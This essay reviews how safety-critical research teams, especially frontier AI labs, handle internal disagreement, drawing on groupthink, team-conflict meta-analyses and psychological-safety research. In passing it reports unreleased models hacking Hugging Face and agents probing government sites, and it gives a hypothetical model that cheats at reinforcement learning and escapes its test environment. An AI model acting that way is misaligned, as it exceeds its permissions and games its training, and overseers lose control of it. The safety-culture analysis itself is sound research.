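# How much internal disagreement safety-critical research teams can tolerate

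## The two ways a team can fail, and the terms needed to discuss them

A safety-critical research team is a group whose experiments could seriously harm others if something goes wrong. Examples include virologists who alter dangerous pathogens and engineers at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Members of these teams sometimes disagree about whether an experiment is safe enough to run. A team can fail in two ways. It can continue work it should have stopped, because nobody objected or because the objections had no effect. Or its members can argue for so long, or so bitterly, that they can neither stop the work nor continue it.

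A dispute of this kind was under way at two frontier labs in late 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who knew of the internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some insiders thought there was a technical solution to controlling these models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Because the sources are anonymous and the article doesn't report how many people were on each side, it is better evidence of what the dispute is about than of how widespread it is.

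### How research differs from running a plant or an airline

Engineers mostly use the term "safety-critical" for aviation, nuclear power and civil infrastructure. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a key belief in that kind of engineering is that people can often foresee and avoid catastrophic accidents if they attend to process and learn from near-misses. Airlines are well placed to do this because they fly known types of aircraft many thousands of times, and investigators publish what they find when one fails.

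A research team has less to go on, because its job is to find out what the system does. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that large training runs "are experiments" whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them and become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. Pachocki also thinks the field lacks a satisfactory theory of generalisation, meaning an account of how a model will act in situations unlike those in its training. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear energy as the closest parallel to frontier AI, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear by comparison.

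The accident record is also short. AI labs have had incidents, including one in 2026 in which unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But an incident with one model may not predict how a successor with different abilities will behave. A clean record can be worse than no record. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986 after nine successful launches, which contributed to the neglect of safety warnings before the tenth.

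Few people can judge the danger, and many of them learned the subject in the same places. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a community that formed and passed on its ideas through career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes a warning about monoculture from their ethnography, since the community has close-knit networks and a shared jargon, and relies heavily on trust and reputation. Money also influences judgement. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) calls the conflict of interest of developers who assess their own products "unquestionable", although it argues this from general principles and does not measure the effect. A safety researcher whose standing depends on there being a danger has an interest in the opposite direction.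 Experts with shared training can still disagree, as the quarrels at Anthropic and OpenAI show, but when ten of them agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than that of ten people who reached their views separately.

### Facts, acceptable risk and the project itself

Airlines and their regulators largely agree on what a safe flight is, but the goal may be less clear in AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists "potentially ambiguous safety goals" among the features that make AI hard to regulate, along with the opacity of the models and companies' control over them. When people can dispute the goal itself, colleagues who seem to be having one argument may be having several.

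Team members may disagree about the facts, such as what a model can do or whether a safeguard will hold. More evidence can in principle settle these disagreements. They may also agree about the facts but disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Two researchers who both put the chance of a serious escape at one in a thousand can reach opposite conclusions about going ahead, and measuring that chance further won't resolve their disagreement. Finally, they may disagree about whether the project should exist. A member who thinks it shouldn't would object even to a run that met every safety standard the team had set.

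All three appear in Mills's account. Whether anyone can find a way to control the new models is a question of fact. Whether to release them or keep them for internal use is largely a question of acceptable risk, and whether to train more of them is a question about the project.

It is often hard to tell from outside which kind of disagreement is involved. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a pause in some of its model work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were solid enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The companies may have differed in how much risk they would accept, but they also had different models and safeguards, so each could have been right about its own situation. The confusion does more damage inside a team. A member who thinks the project should not exist may end up contesting an evaluation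 result because the evaluation is the only item on the agenda. Colleagues respond with more tests, which do not resolve the objection.

### From a private doubt to a halt

A private doubt has no effect on a decision. It becomes dissent when the person who holds it tells the people who decide. Dissent falls well short of a halt, which occurs only when the work stops.

The American plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 shows how much these can differ. The psychologist Irving Janis recounts in his early-1970s essay *Groupthink* that Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, set out strong objections in a memorandum to the president and the secretary of state, but raised only "a few timid questions" at the White House meetings. When Kennedy asked each member to vote for or against the plan, he skipped Schlesinger, whose misgivings he knew. The president's brother later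 took Schlesinger aside and told him not to push the matter further. The invasion went ahead even though the people in charge had received Schlesinger's objections in writing.

Sometimes doubts do not get even that far. American army officers speak of "the bus to Abilene", after a story that a retired colonel retells in Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink*. A family travels to Abilene on a hot day because each member thinks the others want to go, and on arrival they learn that none of them had wanted to.

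Encouraging people to speak deals with the Abilene problem, but it would have helped Schlesinger less. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, makes the general point that a good safety culture can make it more legitimate to question a plan or refuse to proceed, but that whether the refusal changes anything depends on authority, incentives and how the organisation makes decisions.

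### Kinds of conflict and kinds of error

Research on teams distinguishes three kinds of conflict, and safety decisions can go wrong in two directions. To keep the terms apart, suppose a lab is training a model by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards for passing tests. Halfway through, the scores jump, and the logs contain signs that the model has found a way to cheat.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the training run |
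|---|---|---|
| Task conflict | Disagreement about the content of the work, such as what the evidence shows or which option is best | One researcher blames a few faulty tests; another thinks the model has learned to get round restrictions in general |
| Relationship conflict | Personal friction and dislike between members of a team | The two researchers think each other careless and stop reading each other's analyses |
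| Process conflict | Disagreement about who does what, who decides and how resources are shared | The training group and the safety group each believe that the decision to pause is theirs |
| Missed hazard | The error of continuing work that the team should have stopped | The run continues, and the model uses the same trick to break out of its test environment |
| False stop | The error of halting work that was safe | The team halts for three weeks and then traces the suspicious entries to a logging fault |

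The definitions of conflict broadly follow *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (de Wit, 2013), a review of research on teams. Task conflict can help a group by preventing premature agreement and making members examine one another's ideas more critically. It also takes up attention and can push people into black-and-white thinking, and members may take a challenge to their argument as a judgment of their competence. Relationship conflict threatens people's sense of themselves, which makes them hostile, and it takes time away from the work. Process conflict easily turns personal, because being given a lesser job or no say can feel like an insult. It can also be useful, particularly early in a project, when a dispute over responsibilities may reveal a bad arrangement while the team can still change it.

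The two errors pull against each other. With the same evidence in hand, a team that stops at weaker signs of danger will miss fewer hazards and make more false stops. Only better evidence reduces both. A little arithmetic shows where the line falls. Let p be the probability that the run is hazardous, H the harm from a missed hazard and C the cost of a false stop. Continuing has an expected cost of p × H, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Stopping is therefore the cheaper choice when

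p > C / (C + H).

If missing a hazard would be 99 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the team should stop the run whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. Most members could then think the run is probably fine and still be wrong to continue it.

The formula also helps sort disagreements. Disagreements about the facts are about p, while disagreements about acceptable risk are about H and C, or about whether expected cost is the right basis for a decision when the harm might be irreversible. The formula doesn't cover the objection that the project should not exist, because it treats the project as given.

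### Groupthink, and the doubt about its evidence

Janis used Schlesinger's silence as part of a larger theory of groupthink, a state in which the members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. He listed eight symptoms, among them an illusion of invulnerability, self-censorship, pressure on doubters and "mindguards", members who shield the leader from unwelcome information. The idea became famous, but the evidence for it is thin. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies. These rarely found the full pattern, and few of the experiments produced the bad decisions that the theory predicts. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022), by a long-standing critic of the theory, cites an experiment from 2000 that tested 23 of its predictions. Two held up, and seven came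 out significantly in the opposite direction. A more favorable review, *Alive and well after 25 years* (1998), credits the theory with "considerable heuristic value", meaning that it has suggested useful things to look for.

The claim that close-knit groups are the dangerous ones is the weakest part of Janis's theory, and the part a manager would be most tempted to act on. Aldag points to a study in which cohesion was associated with less self-censorship and more dissent. People do keep quiet in meetings, as Schlesinger himself attested, but Janis's theory doesn't justify breaking up a friendly team.

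### Being ready to stop

Even a team that voices its doubts may be unable to act on them. Raymond Arnold's 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, raises this concern. “Carefully bootstrapped alignment” is his name for a family of plans in which a lab uses weak AI to learn how to control stronger AI, then makes its systems more powerful step by step. The plans assume, usually without stating it, that the lab will pause if the next step looks too dangerous. Arnold thinks this assumption needs as much work as the technical ones. In his view, an indefinite pause has to be a real possibility at every step, and everyone with power in the organisation has to treat being ready to stop as one of their primary jobs. That includes the engineers, who could take what they know to another company.

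Much of the post explains why this is hard. The signs of danger are subtle, and people are slow to notice evidence that would force them to abandon a major plan. Employees who do not believe in the risk will find ways round the safety procedures, especially if past procedures seemed to be just for show. The manager must also decide what staff should do during a pause. Telling them to do nothing demoralises them, but if they choose their own work, they may keep making the models more capable without supervision. Inventing tasks for them takes time the manager needs to think about the danger. If staff have never been told what would happen to them in a pause, they may fear for their jobs and oppose one, and some will leave for a lab that is still running.

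A lab cannot fix all this in the week it finds something alarming. Arnold compares the task to that of an Iowa hospital group, which reported a large fall in serious safety events after about eight years of sustained effort by its management. Hospitals get clear feedback, and everyone in them wants to avoid killing patients. Failures in AI are less clear, and some people in the field expected human-level systems in less than eight years. Arnold therefore concludes that a lab should start immediately, stay small until its culture is sound, and make the task one of its top three priorities. The people Arnold had talked to at AI companies seemed to rank it somewhere in the top seven.

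The argument rests on analogy and on a decade of trying to change how organisations behave, and Arnold admits to having no persuasive case for "top three" for readers whose experience differs. Later evidence is mixed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety frameworks of twelve AI developers, and eight scored 10% or lower on risk culture, though a company's habits may be better or worse than its documents. But OpenAI paused development twice in three months in 2026, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, so a large lab can stop temporarily when an incident forces it to. Pausing indefinitely on a suspicion, before anything has gone wrong, would be much harder.

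### Why "how much" may have no single number

A single number, such as the share of members who object or the days an argument has lasted, would be a poor limit on a team's disagreement. A head count would combine kinds of disagreement that have different effects. Five people who dispute a measurement may be helping the team, while two who no longer speak to each other may be enough to wreck it. A low count is also ambiguous, since the family on its way to Abilene would have recorded no dissent even though none of them wanted to go. And if six objectors learned the same argument from the same forum, their objections may carry little more information than one.

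The probability at which a team should stop depends on H and C, which differ between runs, so a level of doubt that is tolerable in a small test may be far too high for the team's largest model. How much disagreement a team can tolerate also depends on what it can do while the argument continues. A team that can halt a run within the hour and restart it later at modest cost can tolerate weeks of disagreement, but a team that cannot act until everyone agrees cannot tolerate even a single stubborn disagreement.

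## Telling useful disagreement from harmful disagreement

A manager can learn little from the number of objectors, so they have to look at what people disagree about and how they treat each other while disagreeing. Organisational psychologists have studied both since the 1990s, usually by asking members of ordinary work teams how much conflict they have and comparing the answers with how well the teams perform.

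### What the pooled studies found

In a 1995 study of 105 work groups and management teams, Karen Jehn found that members of groups with more task conflict or more relationship conflict were less satisfied and less inclined to stay. Task conflict was also associated with worse work in groups with routine jobs, but in groups with non-routine jobs it did no such damage and sometimes helped. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Jehn's work led many researchers to argue that task conflict could improve a team's performance.

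De Dreu and Weingart then tested this in *Task versus relationship conflict, team performance, and team member satisfaction*, a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 30 earlier studies. They found that task conflict was associated with poor performance about as strongly as relationship conflict was.

In 2012 de Wit, Lindred Greer and Jehn pooled 116 studies of 8,880 groups. This time task conflict had almost no average relationship with performance. To check that this wasn't because they had classified the studies differently, they repeated the analysis on the studies available in 2003. They got the same general pattern as before, so the newer studies had changed the average. Many of the newer studies covered decision-making teams, which had appeared in only five of the earlier studies and now appeared in 23.

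*The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, by Yuan, Yin and Sun, is the largest analysis so far and covers 268 samples of teams from 251 papers. It also includes status conflict, a struggle over rank within the team. All four kinds of conflict were associated with worse performance on average, though the link was weak for task conflict.

| Average correlation with team performance | De Dreu and Weingart | de Wit | Yuan and colleagues |
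|---|---|---|---|
| Task conflict | −0.23 (25 samples) | −0.01 (95 samples; range −0.38 to 0.36) | −0.09 (211 samples; range −0.48 to 0.30) |
| Relationship conflict | −0.22 | −0.16 (80 samples; range −0.43 to 0.10) | −0.28 (204 samples; range −0.61 to 0.05) |
| Process conflict | Not covered | −0.15 (24 samples; range −0.47 to 0.17) | −0.33 (40 samples; range −0.61 to −0.04) |
| Status conflict | Not covered | Not covered | −0.38 (15 samples; range −0.61 to −0.15) |

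The ranges show how much the true correlation probably varies from one setting to another. De Wit's cover 90% of settings and Yuan's cover 80%.

A correlation of zero means that a team's level of conflict doesn't help predict its performance, and a correlation of −1 means that more conflict always goes with worse performance. If conflict and performance were unrelated, 50 out of 100 teams with more conflict than the typical team would be in the better-performing half of all teams. With a correlation of −0.09, about 47 would be, and with −0.28, about 41 (assuming that both measures follow a bell curve). So a manager who knows only that a team argues a lot about its work knows almost nothing about how well it is doing. Knowing that its members dislike each other is somewhat more informative, though many such teams still do well.

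The ranges matter more than the averages here. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, Yuan's figures imply that task conflict goes with better performance in nearly four in ten settings, relationship conflict in about one in seven, and process conflict in about one in fifteen.

Yuan's averages look much worse than de Wit's, partly because the two groups corrected differently for unreliable questionnaires. With a correction like de Wit's, the averages in the *Online Appendix* to Yuan's paper are −0.07 for task conflict, −0.23 for relationship conflict and −0.26 for process conflict. The order stays the same, with process conflict still the most negative. Yuan and colleagues suggest that researchers regard process conflict as generally harmful rather than two-sided. In the example of the suspicious training run, the dispute over whether the training group or the safety group may order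 a pause is therefore the least likely to help. It is also the easiest to prevent, because a lab can settle who decides before the run starts.

### When arguing about the work helps

Task conflict does the most harm when it occurs together with relationship conflict. De Dreu and Weingart found this in 2003, and both later analyses did too. In Yuan and colleagues' data, the predicted correlation between task conflict and performance is about +0.07 in samples where the two kinds of conflict are unrelated, and about −0.29 where they almost always occur together. De Wit estimated the effect of each kind of conflict with the others held constant, and found that task conflict had a small positive relationship with performance (0.15), while the other two kinds had negative relationships that were only marginally significant.

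Task conflict and relationship conflict are hard to tell apart because they usually rise and fall together. Their average correlation in de Wit's data was 0.54. Some of that overlap may come from how the questions are worded. The most common questionnaire, Jehn's, uses the words "conflict" and "disagreements", while a newer one refers to debates and discussions of different ideas. In studies that used the newer one, task and relationship conflict were much less closely related. A manager who asks a team "how much conflict do you have?" may therefore mostly find out how unpleasant things are. It would be better to ask separately whether people debate the evidence and whether they get on.

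The analysts compared studies with each other and found that task conflict looks worse in studies where the two kinds of conflict are closely linked. As de Wit points out, this doesn't strictly mean that a particular team with high levels of both will do badly.

In 2012, de Wit found a correlation between task conflict and performance of +0.09 in top management teams and −0.21 in teams lower down. Senior managers may be better at keeping arguments about strategy from becoming personal, since task conflict and relationship conflict were also less closely linked in their teams. But Yuan and colleagues found no reliable difference between top management and other teams, so a lab should not assume that its senior staff can safely argue more than its engineers.

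The evidence on types of work is even less settled. De Dreu and Weingart found that conflict did more harm in complex work than in production work, the opposite of what Jehn's study had suggested. De Wit found no difference once other conditions were taken into account. Yuan and colleagues found the worst results for task conflict in production and service work, which roughly agrees with Jehn. Research on dangerous systems is not routine work, so the latest result is mildly encouraging for such teams, but the three analyses disagree too much to be a good basis for policy.

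How researchers measure performance makes a larger difference. Yuan and colleagues sorted their samples by the kind of result that each study recorded:

| Measure of performance | Samples | Average correlation with task conflict | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision quality | 8 | 0.19 | −0.29 to 0.67 |
| Financial performance | 8 | 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.39 |
| Innovativeness | 35 | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.14 |
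| Student grades | 44 | −0.02 | −0.12 to 0.08 |
| Results in simulations | 17 | −0.04 | −0.16 to 0.08 |
| Team effectiveness (how well the team meets its goals) | 99 | −0.21 | −0.28 to −0.15 |

Decision quality is the measure closest to what a safety-critical team needs, and it has the most favourable average. De Wit also found task conflict more positively related to performance in studies that measured decision quality than in those that used a general rating. But the average of 0.19 comes from only eight samples, totalling 528 teams, and its margin of error ranges from substantial harm to a very large benefit. Argument may well improve decisions, as is commonly believed, but these surveys don't establish it. None of the studies of process conflict in Yuan's collection measured decision quality.

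The strong negative result for team effectiveness is easier to understand, because a team that spends a week arguing about a safeguard has a week less to meet its targets. In a business, that week of argument brings little benefit in return, but in a lab it may be necessary to get the safeguard right.

Even when task conflict doesn't harm the work, it may reduce goodwill. In De Wit's analysis, task conflict had a correlation of −0.45 with team members' trust and −0.31 with their commitment. The correlations for relationship and process conflict were more strongly negative. This matters for a team that will have to argue again about the next experiment, because trust helps keep arguments about evidence from becoming personal.

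### How the team argues

*Moving Beyond Relationship and Task Conflict* (DeChurch, Mesmer-Magnus and Doty, 2013) argues that researchers had paid too much attention to how much teams disagree and too little to how they handle it. The paper pools 45 studies of 3,218 teams and distinguishes four ways of handling conflict. Members can discuss their differences openly, collaborate by looking for a solution everyone can accept, compete by holding firmly to their positions, or avoid the subject.

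Openness (0.33) and collaboration (0.31) correlated positively with performance, while competing (−0.23) and avoiding (−0.17) correlated negatively. In some settings, though, avoidance seemed to do no harm. The authors suggest that a team may sometimes do well to ignore a personal quarrel and get on with the job.

The amount of task and relationship conflict accounted for about 3% of the difference in performance between teams, and adding collaboration, competition and avoidance accounted for another 13%. When the researchers reversed the order, the ways of handling conflict accounted for about 15% and the amount of conflict added less than 2%. This suggests that a manager would learn much more from watching how a team handles one heated meeting than from surveying how often its members disagree.

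That result is easy to overinterpret, since people in a successful team may remember their arguments as open and collaborative because things turned out well. Collaboration can also lead to unsafe decisions. One questionnaire has an item on whether the team looks for a solution "acceptable to us", but an acceptable solution may still be dangerous. If half a team thinks a model can escape its test environment and the other half thinks it can't, running the experiment for half the planned time may please everyone without making it safe. Openness is the better guide because it requires people to state their objections but not to compromise.

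### When only a few people see a disagreement

Most of these studies average the members' answers, so a team in which everyone sees some conflict can get the same score as one in which a single person sees a lot. Sinha, Janardhanan and colleagues (2016), in *Skewed Task Conflicts in Teams*, suspected that the second pattern was more useful. They expected that a member who alone saw a disagreement would raise it tactfully, and that colleagues would listen because they didn't feel attacked.

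They tested this on 571 postgraduate students at an Indian business school, in 120 teams of four or five. Each team acted as a company's board in a business simulation and competed with the others for profit. Teams in which one or two members saw much more task conflict than the rest tended to make more money (a correlation of 0.29). The result held after the researchers controlled for the team's average level of conflict and earlier profits. Earlier profits also didn't predict which teams had this pattern, which makes it less likely that success had produced it.

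The second study covered 41 existing teams at a financial company in the Netherlands. The pattern had no direct relationship with supervisors' ratings of performance. However, teams with the pattern tended to have more open discussion, and teams with more open discussion tended to get better ratings. This result is weaker and comes from a small sample, and the chain of cause and effect is the researchers' interpretation.

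The finding in the student data most relevant to a safety-critical team is that the members who saw more conflict reported disagreements with colleagues who did not report disagreeing with them. Sinha and colleagues take this as a sign of tact. It could equally mean that the others had failed to notice an objection, and a manager cannot tell which from a profit figure. The second possibility is alarming in a lab, because the one person who sees a disagreement may also be the one who has seen the hazard. Other researchers have run experiments on a separate question, whether a lone dissenter improves a group's thinking by speaking up.

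### When an argument turns personal

Members who take criticism of their argument personally may respond defensively, and their colleagues may then become defensive too. In *When Task Conflict Becomes Personal*, Günter, van Emmerik and colleagues (2016) looked for the conditions under which this happens. They surveyed 60 teams three times, in March, April and June 2010, at a Dutch organisation that cares for people with mental and physical disabilities.

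Disagreement about the work (task conflict) was associated with growing dislike between members (relationship conflict) only in teams whose members thought the team was performing poorly. The researchers think people are proud to belong to a successful team and will put up with irritations to protect it, but they did not measure pride directly. Only 35% of the employees they contacted gave usable answers in the first survey, falling to 22% in the third. Still, this is one of the few studies to follow teams over time.

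Schaeffner, Huettermann and colleagues (2014) give the explanation some support. They found that a shared sense of belonging to the team weakened the link between task conflict and relationship conflict. This effect was strongest when task conflict was at a medium level, and weaker when it was high.

If this also holds in research labs, arguments about safety are most dangerous just after something has gone wrong. A team that has had an incident or fallen behind a rival has more to argue about than usual, and its members think worse of their own performance. A manager who wants a frank review at that point has reason to remind people beforehand of what the team does well, rather than waiting until someone has been insulted.

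Another reason to act early is that relationship conflict may become more harmful with time. The *Online Appendix* reports that, in studies that measured conflict more than once, the link between relationship conflict and poor performance grew stronger over time, while the link for task conflict did not. Humphrey, Aime and colleagues (2017) argue in *Team conflict dynamics* that relationship conflict between just two members can hinder the exchange of information in a team. This could easily happen in a lab where one of the two runs the evaluations and the other trains the model.

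### Is a moderate amount best?

Managers often hear that a team should have some disagreement but not too much. The evidence for this advice is mixed, even on creativity. In 2006 Carsten De Dreu reported that work teams were most innovative when task conflict was moderate. In 2010 Farh, Lee and Farh found the same pattern for creativity in 71 information technology project teams in greater China. The pattern was strongest early in a project, and in later phases task conflict had no relationship with creativity. *Investigating the pathways between swift trust and team creativity*, a study of nursing students in Taiwan, cites one earlier study in which creativity peaked at a moderate level of task conflict and another in which creativity rose with task conflict.

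The meta-analyses offer an indirect test of whether a moderate amount of conflict is best for performance. If it is, more conflict should help teams that argue little and hurt teams that argue a lot. De Wit found weak evidence of this. Task conflict looked somewhat worse in studies with a high average level of it, but the result did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Yuan and colleagues, with about twice as many samples, found the reverse, with task conflict looking worst where there was little of it. According to the *Online Appendix*, the relationship with performance began to improve only once the average level in a sample passed 2.30 on a five-point scale.

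Yuan and colleagues think that teams unused to disagreement may handle it badly, while teams with more practice have learned to work through it. If so, labs should have people practise on small disputes before they face a large one. But the effect of the average level of disagreement disappeared when the researchers accounted for other features of the studies, so it may reflect some other difference between the studies.

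None of this refutes De Dreu or the Farhs. They looked at innovation and creativity, and a comparison between studies can miss a hump that exists among the teams within each study. A hump whose two sides cancelled out would also produce an average correlation near zero, like the 0.05 for innovativeness. The claim therefore remains a possibility for creative work early in a project, but it hasn't held up as a general rule about performance, and nobody has shown it for safety. It would also be hard to apply, because "moderate" here means a score on a questionnaire, which a manager can't translate into a number of objections or a length of argument.

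### What close teams do well

Janis's warning about close-knit groups has little support, and direct evidence favours cohesion. In a 2003 meta-analysis, Daniel Beal and colleagues found that more cohesive groups generally performed better. The relationship was stronger where members' jobs depended more heavily on each other, as they do in most laboratories. Liking for one another, commitment to the task and pride in the group each contributed.

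They found that cohesion was more closely related to efficiency, meaning what a group achieves for the effort it puts in, than to effectiveness, meaning what it achieves regardless of effort. This should make a safety team more careful, because a close team may be very good at carrying out a plan, even one it should have dropped.

Closeness doesn't seem to require agreement, though. In de Wit's data, task conflict had an average correlation of zero with cohesion, with wide variation between studies, while relationship conflict had a correlation of −0.44. The kind of closeness also matters. *Exploring the Association Between Relationship Conflict and Group Performance* (2016) reports a laboratory study in which group members each held different information and had to combine it to reach the right answer. Relationship conflict made their decisions less accurate, apparently by weakening their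 shared commitment to the task. How much they liked each other did not explain the loss of accuracy. A lab that wants the benefits of cohesion might therefore do more by making sure that everyone cares about getting the safety question right than by organising social events.

### Why these figures cannot set a limit for a dangerous project

Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary teams describing themselves. Yuan and colleagues included only studies in which members reported their own conflict, and in many of these the same people also rated the team's performance. Someone having a bad month may rate both more negatively. The estimated correlation between task conflict and performance was −0.26 in studies where members rated their own team's performance, compared with −0.08 where the rating came from another source. Relationship conflict showed a similar gap.

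Poor performance can also cause conflict, and Günter's study of care teams suggests that it makes disagreements more likely to turn personal. The average correlation between task conflict and performance was −0.17 when researchers measured both at once, but −0.03, indistinguishable from zero, when they measured conflict first and performance later. That difference faded after Yuan and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies, so it doesn't settle which causes the other. For relationship conflict, the timing made almost no difference, which is some reason to think that personal hostility itself harms performance.

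The last difficulty is that the studies in Yuan's collection measured performance, which is different from safety. They recorded profits, student grades, supervisors' ratings and similar results, and Yuan's categories include none for accidents or missed hazards. Such studies would have trouble detecting the rare occasions when disagreement prevents a disaster, which is the benefit a safety-critical team most wants from it. A team that ran a hazardous experiment without an accident and finished on schedule would probably earn a high rating, and the data would record a colleague's objections only as task conflict.

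## Getting doubts voiced before a decision

Surveys of conflict can only count disagreements that somebody noticed. A team about to run a dangerous experiment also needs to hear the doubts its members have kept to themselves. Organisational psychologists use "voice" to mean raising a problem or an idea with someone who has the power to act on it, and "silence" to mean holding it back. Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, points out that a person with nothing to report isn't silent in this sense, though a manager may not be able to tell the difference.

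### Why people keep doubts to themselves

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people who worked full-time while studying for a business degree. Of these, 34 had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. One man at a not-for-profit organisation told them: "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything". The interviewees gave these reasons, and most gave more than one:

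| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Their own low rank, short service or inexperience | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
| An organisation closed to criticism from below | 30% |
| Fear of damaging relationships they relied on | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion | 22.5% |
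| Worry about harming or embarrassing someone else | 20% |
| An unsupportive or unapproachable boss | 20% |

Fewer than a quarter mentioned punishment, so a promise not to retaliate would not address most of these reasons. The fear of being labeled is harder to deal with because the label comes from colleagues, who often mean no harm. Once they think of someone as difficult, they may consult that person less, and the person then struggles to get information and cooperation. This would be a serious problem for a lab evaluator who depends on the training group for access to the model.

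Of the 34, 26 also said that colleagues knew about the same problem and felt just as uncomfortable raising it. Some had learned to keep quiet by seeing what happened to someone who spoke up. The interviewees had volunteered for a study about speaking up and worked in fields such as finance, consulting and advertising, so the figures are better evidence of why people keep quiet than of how common silence is in laboratories.

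Morrison's 2014 review groups people's reasons for staying silent around two questions: whether speaking up will change anything, and whether it will harm them. But she thinks this account is too rational. Fear can stop people from weighing these questions fully. People also learn early in life to assume that challenging a superior is dangerous, and they apply that assumption even to a boss who is easy to talk to. An approachable manager may therefore hear few doubts and wrongly conclude that all is well.

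Morrison's later review, *Employee Voice and Silence: Taking Stock a Decade Later* (2023), reports evidence that speaking up depends most on whether people expect to have an effect, while holding back depends most on whether they feel safe. A lab that makes it safe to object but never acts on an objection has therefore addressed only one cause of silence, and it may be the less common one. SIOP's *The Bridge Connecting Science and Practice*, a review for practitioners, cites some evidence that apathy is a more common reason for silence than fear.

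Safety objections are especially uncomfortable to raise. According to Morrison's later review, pointing out a problem makes the speaker more anxious, whereas making a suggestion makes them prouder. Supervisors also gave high-status employees more credit for speaking up, even when low-status employees did so more often. Many studies have examined how leaders might help, but Morrison finds the results so inconsistent that it is "unclear how to best advise organizational leaders".

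### What psychological safety does, and what it may cost

The best-known remedy for fear is psychological safety, which Edmondson (1999) defines in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". Members who hold this belief expect that colleagues won't humiliate or punish them for admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. Psychological safety is different from closeness, and Edmondson and Michaela Kerrissey have tried to correct the misconception that it means being nice to avoid arguments, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. *Years together don't make speaking up easier* (Halvorsen, 2026) describes Norwegian research which found that long-serving colleagues do not automatically feel safer with one another.

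Edmondson had noticed in an earlier study that teams within one hospital could differ sharply in how safe it felt to report mistakes. A nurse in one team said you were never afraid to tell the nurse manager about a drug error, while a nurse in another said people who made mistakes were put on trial. A lab-wide average could hide the same difference between two research groups.

For her 1999 study, Edmondson surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer, and 135 managers outside the teams who received their work. Members rated statements about psychological safety, such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team", and reported how often their team sought feedback, discussed errors and looked for better ways of working, which Edmondson called learning behaviour. Psychological safety had a correlation of 0.80 with members' reports of learning behaviour, 0.60 with the managers'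 ratings of it, and 0.47 with the managers' ratings of team performance. Once she took learning behaviour into account, psychological safety no longer predicted performance, which fits the idea that it helps by allowing a team to learn.

The survey can't rule out that success made the teams feel safe. But teams felt safer when their leader coached them (0.63) and when they had the information and resources they needed (0.70), so a manager might start with those.

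Later research on teams also links psychological safety to sharing information, with an average correlation of about 0.50, and to performance, at about 0.29. Among individual employees, though, the correlation with performance is about 0.40 when someone rates the performance and only 0.07 when researchers measure it objectively. Studies of whole teams don't show that gap. A more basic weakness is that all 217 studies covered by *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* relied on self-reports, and none observed behaviour. A lab therefore can't learn from them how often a researcher who feels safe actually reports a hazard.

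Deng, Leung, Lam and Huang (2019), in *Slacking Off in Comfort*, propose that psychological safety encourages people to speak by reducing their fear of failure, but also reduces their motivation to work. They measured motivation partly by asking whether people were the first to arrive and the last to leave, but people who go home on time may be less afraid rather than less motivated.

*The Limits of Psychological Safety* (Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli, 2023) gives a stronger warning, concluding from five studies that very high levels can harm performance on routine tasks unless the team holds its members accountable. In Knowledge at Wharton's *The Downside of Psychological Safety in the Workplace*, Cappelli gives the example of a nurse, who should follow the standard protocol for administering medicine and not experiment. The practitioners' site Psych Safety, which favours the concept, disputes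 the statistics in its critique of the paper. In the three studies that report where the supposed harm begins, it does so only at the 97th percentile of safety or above, and the researchers report no test of whether the downturn is real. The critics accept that a decline is still possible. Labs have routine tasks too, such as checking containment, but a researcher can follow a containment protocol exactly while arguing that it is inadequate.

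### When each person holds part of the evidence

A team can also miss a hazard when nobody is afraid to speak up. This can happen when each member knows something the others don't and only the combined evidence shows which option is best, a situation psychologists call a hidden profile. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus tested this with groups of four. They found that 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, compared with 18% when the information was divided to form a hidden profile.

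*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) traces this failure to two habits. Groups often compare preferences and settle on one before they have gone through the evidence. When they do discuss the evidence, members tend to bring up facts that everyone already knows, partly because more people can mention them, and facts that support the option they already prefer.

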